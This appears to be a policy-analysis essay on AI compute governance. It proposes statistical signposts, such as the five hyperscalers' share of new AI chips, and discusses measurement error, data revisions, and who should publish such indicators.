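The five American hyperscalers held 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grows by a factor g in a year and these owners buy a share q of the new chips, then:

new share = (old share ÷ g) + q × (1 − 1/g)

With a stock that triples and owners who buy 60% of the new chips:

(71% ÷ 3) + (60% × 2/3) ≈ 64%

A second year like that would bring them to 61%. Each such year closes two-thirds of the remaining gap between the share of existing stock and the share of new purchases. In a slower market, the same change in buying would take much longer to appear. If the stock grew only 1.3-fold, the share would still be about 68% after a year.

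The share of new sales gives an earlier warning than the share of the stock. Suppose the hyperscalers' purchases dropped to 60% of sales tomorrow. The sales figure would show the whole drop in the next quarter, while their share of the stock would fall by less than three points. For a baseline, the hyperscalers held 63% of about 1.6 million H100e at the start of 2024 and 14.3 million of 20.2 million two years later, so their share of the chips sold in between was:

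(14.3 − 1.0) ÷ (20.2 − 1.6) ≈ 72%

The speed also determines how much a government must prepare in advance. Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be a warning and, if so, whether it will leave enough time to act. If not, planners should consider acting now. Suppose officials decide that a rule covering only the hyperscalers is inadequate once those companies hold less than 65% of the stock. If the hyperscalers' share of purchases fell to 60% and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, their share of the stock would fall to 65% in about ten months. The Biden administration took eleven months to get from its executive order to a proposed cluster rule, which it never finalized. A government that waited for the signal before drafting a broader rule would probably be too late. It could instead draft one now and hold it in reserve, which would be a hedging action in RAND's sense.

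### Telling a trend from noise

Any estimate of the share has an error, and a comparison of two estimates has the errors of both. If each reading has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

By the usual test, a change has to be about twice its standard error before one can rule out chance, which here means 14 points. A share that really fell by 3 points a year would take almost five years to fall that far:

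(2 × 7.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.7 years

Even then, the measured fall would have only a 50% chance of passing the test, because the error would make it look smaller than it was about half the time. The government would have to wait nearly seven years for an 80% chance.

| Standard error of each reading | Years to show a fall of 3 points a year | Years to show a fall of 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.9 | 0.8 |
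| 5 points | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 15 points | 14 | 6 |

If we treat the estimated range for named owners as a 90% interval, it implies an error of about 2 points. The 30–79% interval for the share of compute at known sites implies an error of 15 points, so nobody could use that share to detect a slow decline.

More frequent readings help. Thirteen quarterly readings over three years, each with a standard error of 5 points, would reveal the same 3-point annual decline if their errors were independent. An error of 5 points seems realistic for a single quarter. Over the five quarters for which figures are available, the hyperscale share of Nvidia's data-center revenue had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, though some of that variation was real change.

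A constant bias is much less harmful. If the method always puts the share 4 points too low, the change between two readings is still right. The Oracle mistake that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 was a nearly constant bias. It had lowered the hyperscalers' share by about 4 points, but the increase since early 2024 by only about 1. Mixing old and corrected figures does more harm. Comparing the old 60% for the start of 2024, from an Epoch AI newsletter, with the corrected 71% for the end of 2025 gives an increase of 11 points instead of 8.

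The bias has to stay constant, though, and changes in the industry can shift it. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. If the whole industry went from three months to three weeks while a statistician kept assuming three months, the statistician would underestimate the number of running chips, and a true site coverage of 38% would appear as 46%.

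Keeping the method fixed can also hide a real change. Epoch AI reused its 2024 estimates of AMD's buyers for 2025. If Meta had bought half as many AMD chips that year and a neocloud had bought the rest, the central estimate would have stayed the same. A usable signpost needs new evidence about buyers for each reading as well as a fixed method.

### Three candidates

Each candidate below tests a different assumption. The trigger values are examples, because a government would have to decide how much coverage its own rule needs.

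| | Hyperscalers' share of new chips | Home share of new chips | Share of expected reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption tested | A few known companies buy most AI chips | Most AI chips go to the regulator's own territory | Owners obey the reporting law |
| Exact quantity | H100e sold to five named companies ÷ all H100e sold, over four quarters | H100e arriving in the country ÷ all H100e delivered worldwide, over four quarters | H100e that owners report ÷ H100e that the law should cover |
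| Sources | Chip designers' accounts and customer records | Customs records and estimates of domestic production | Owners' reports and chip designers' sales |
| Publisher | A statistics agency, with a research group as a check | The customs authority or a research group | The regulator that collects the reports |
| Schedule | Quarterly | Twice a year | Yearly |
| Trigger | Below 67% | Below 67% | Below 90% |
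| Response | Extend the duty to any company above a set total of compute | Seek reporting agreements with the countries receiving the chips | Inspect sites and fine owners who don't report |

The trigger for hyperscalers is a yearly average below 67%, two standard errors below the 72% baseline. The standard error is 2.5 points because the yearly figure averages four quarterly readings with independent errors of 5 points each. If the true share were still 72%, the average would fall below 67% by chance about 2% of the time. If the true share had fallen to 60%, the average would almost always be below 67%.

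A rough reading for 2026 is already below it. Hyperscale customers provided 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the three quarters to October. If Nvidia still supplied 64% of the world's new compute, as it did of the stock at the end of 2025, its sales to them would be about 36% of all new compute. The hyperscalers had acquired about nine-tenths of the other designers' chips by the end of 2025. Anthropic's order of TPUs, worth 1.4 million H100e, would cut that to about 78% of this year's chips:

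(0.64 × 56%) + (0.36 × 78%) ≈ 64%

Officials following the table would now have to extend the duty to more companies, but they would have reason to check the new figure first. The baseline comes from Epoch AI's model, while the new figure relies partly on Nvidia's revenue categories, and Nvidia may count more than five companies as hyperscale. Anthropic's order also accounts for about half of the fall from 72%, and Anthropic is a well-known buyer. A fixed list of companies therefore needs a yearly review. When the publisher adds a company, it should calculate one year's figure with both the old and the new list, so that users can see how much of the change comes from the longer list and how much from a change in buying.

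The home share of the United States, by contrast, has risen. The country received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何, compared with 72% over the whole period since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the same months, Nvidia's sales were shifting away from the hyperscalers. Chips therefore seem to be spreading among more owners while gathering in one country, and a single signpost would have shown only one of these trends. Under both trends, a law that applies to everyone on American soil would be gaining coverage, while one that applies only to the five largest companies would be losing it.

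The last candidate could be published only by a government with a reporting law, and it would have triggered a response immediately in Europe, where only 36% of data centers submitted their energy reports in the first round.

A know-your-customer rule would need its own signpost, such as the share of leading developers' compute that they rent. The data on their compute are still too limited to provide such a signpost.

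### A better map is not a more visible world

Epoch AI's map of data centers covered about 15% of the world's deployed compute in November 2025 and 46% in December 2026. The rise mostly reflects more searching, so the map's coverage is not a reliable signpost for how visible the world's compute is.

The map's own history allows a rough split. Without the entries and revisions made after June, it would have held about 9.8 million H100e in September instead of 13.9 million, and its coverage would have been 31% instead of 44%:

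9.8 ÷ (13.9 ÷ 0.44) ≈ 31%

Coverage had been 26% in March, so about 5 of the 18 points gained by September came from construction at sites already on the list. The other 13 came from new entries and revisions, which don't show whether chips are moving to places that are harder to find. If more compute went to small buildings while Epoch AI hired more analysts, coverage could still rise until the analysts ran out of large sites to find.

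Press reports add further confusion. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) describes more than 60 sites, some still under construction, with about 12 million H100e and 27% of the world's deployed compute in July. Dividing 12 million by 27% implies that 44 million H100e were running worldwide, more than the estimate for December. The 12 million presumably includes chips not yet installed.

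A random sample would be a better test. An agency could draw 400 chip deliveries from sellers' records, choosing larger deliveries with proportionally higher probability, and check how many went to sites already on the map. At 46% coverage, the standard error would be:

√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.5 points

That is about a sixth of the current estimate's error, and it doesn't require knowing the world total. The agency would have to repeat the check with the same search effort each year, or at least record how the effort changed. It would also need records that only the sellers have.

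### Revisions and missing data

Published estimates keep changing after release. In the data table of Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, most rows show when the estimate was generated, and a separate column marks incomplete periods. In its notes on Huawei, Epoch AI warns readers not to take the intervals "too literally". Officials who publish their own series should go further by recalculating all past values whenever the method changes and keeping the old versions available. They should compare the trigger only with values from the same version.

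A worse problem is that the underlying data might change or stop. Between mid-2024 and January 2026, Nvidia twice changed the category it used to describe its largest customers to investors, according to a list kept by Epoch AI. For the quarter ending in October 2025, it gave no figure. Nvidia has since begun publishing the split in dollars, which is much better, but it could stop doing so.

Nvidia's accounts are also less dependable than they looked a month ago. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) says that the company delayed its filing because of weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. Nvidia is also rechecking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with American rules, and whether this affects its accounts. It had already announced the quarter's revenue in November. The problem may be small, but much of the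 world's chip count depends on these accounts, and a signpost that uses them would need a rule for late or restated figures.

According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's current quarter has an extra week, which would add about 8% to a normal quarter's sales without any change in demand. This should barely affect the hyperscalers' share, but anyone using the same accounts to estimate growth in the stock of compute has to correct for it.

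Nvidia can also move the indicator by changing its lending terms. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, argues that neoclouds depend on Nvidia's financial support. He attributes a fall in their share of its data-center sales, from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter, to tighter financing from Nvidia. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because his category also includes industrial and business customers and a change of about one point is well within the noise. If he is right, the indicator could recover for a while because of a credit decision, with no change in what regulators can see.

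### Who should publish it

Dewar and colleagues point out that the planners who choose a signpost aren't always the right people to monitor it. The Army's signposts about foreign technology, for example, were often a job for intelligence agencies.

Epoch AI does most of this work now, and it has advantages a government would struggle to match. It began publishing without waiting for a law, and it shares its data and code, so anyone can repeat the calculation. But its datasets on sales, owners, users and sites rely on the same chip totals, so a mistake in the totals can affect all of them. Its ownership figures apply no legal test, and Epoch AI says its work shouldn't replace the paid research that it can only partly see. These limits are reasonable for a research group, but they make its estimates a weak basis for a figure that could automatically trigger legal duties for companies.

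A statistics agency could require the data from the handful of chip designers that provide more than nine-tenths of the world's AI compute, rather than survey thousands of owners. Each designer could report quarterly how many chips of each model it sold to its largest end customers and which countries it shipped them to. Nvidia already estimates who its end customers are, so the extra work would be modest. The Biden administration expected its cluster-reporting system, which covered far more information, to take companies 5,000 hours a year.

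Such a survey would miss Chinese designers, who wouldn't answer an American or European agency, and it would record the first sale of a chip but not any resale. Official figures can also contradict each other, as Juniewicz shows by comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chips whose location could be verified would solve part of the resale problem. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) reports growing interest in the idea among American policymakers but asks how practical and costly it would be.

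Secrecy is a stronger objection than cost. With only five companies in the numerator, each could subtract its own purchases from the published figure and learn what the other four bought together. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing a four-quarter average rounded to the nearest 5 points. Rounding would add an error of about 1.4 points, which makes little difference to a quarterly reading that already has an error of 5 points but would raise the yearly average's error from 2.5 to about 2.9 points. The agency could avoid this by using the unrounded number for the trigger and publishing only the rounded one, but the public would then have to trust the agency about whether the trigger had gone off.

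Companies would also adapt to the measure once it had consequences. If a falling hyperscaler share brought new duties for neoclouds, Nvidia would have a reason to define "hyperscale" as broadly as possible. A neocloud could sell its chips to an investment fund and lease them back, or buy through several subsidiaries to stay below a company-wide limit. The agency should therefore write the definitions itself and count chips by who controls them, regardless of who holds legal title.

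The best protection is probably to have more than one source. An agency could publish the figure from sellers' reports, a research group could keep estimating it from public accounts, and customs records could test both. Faking all three consistently would be hard. If the official and independent figures drifted more than about 10 points apart, officials should investigate before relying on either, because one of the methods would have stopped measuring what it used to.
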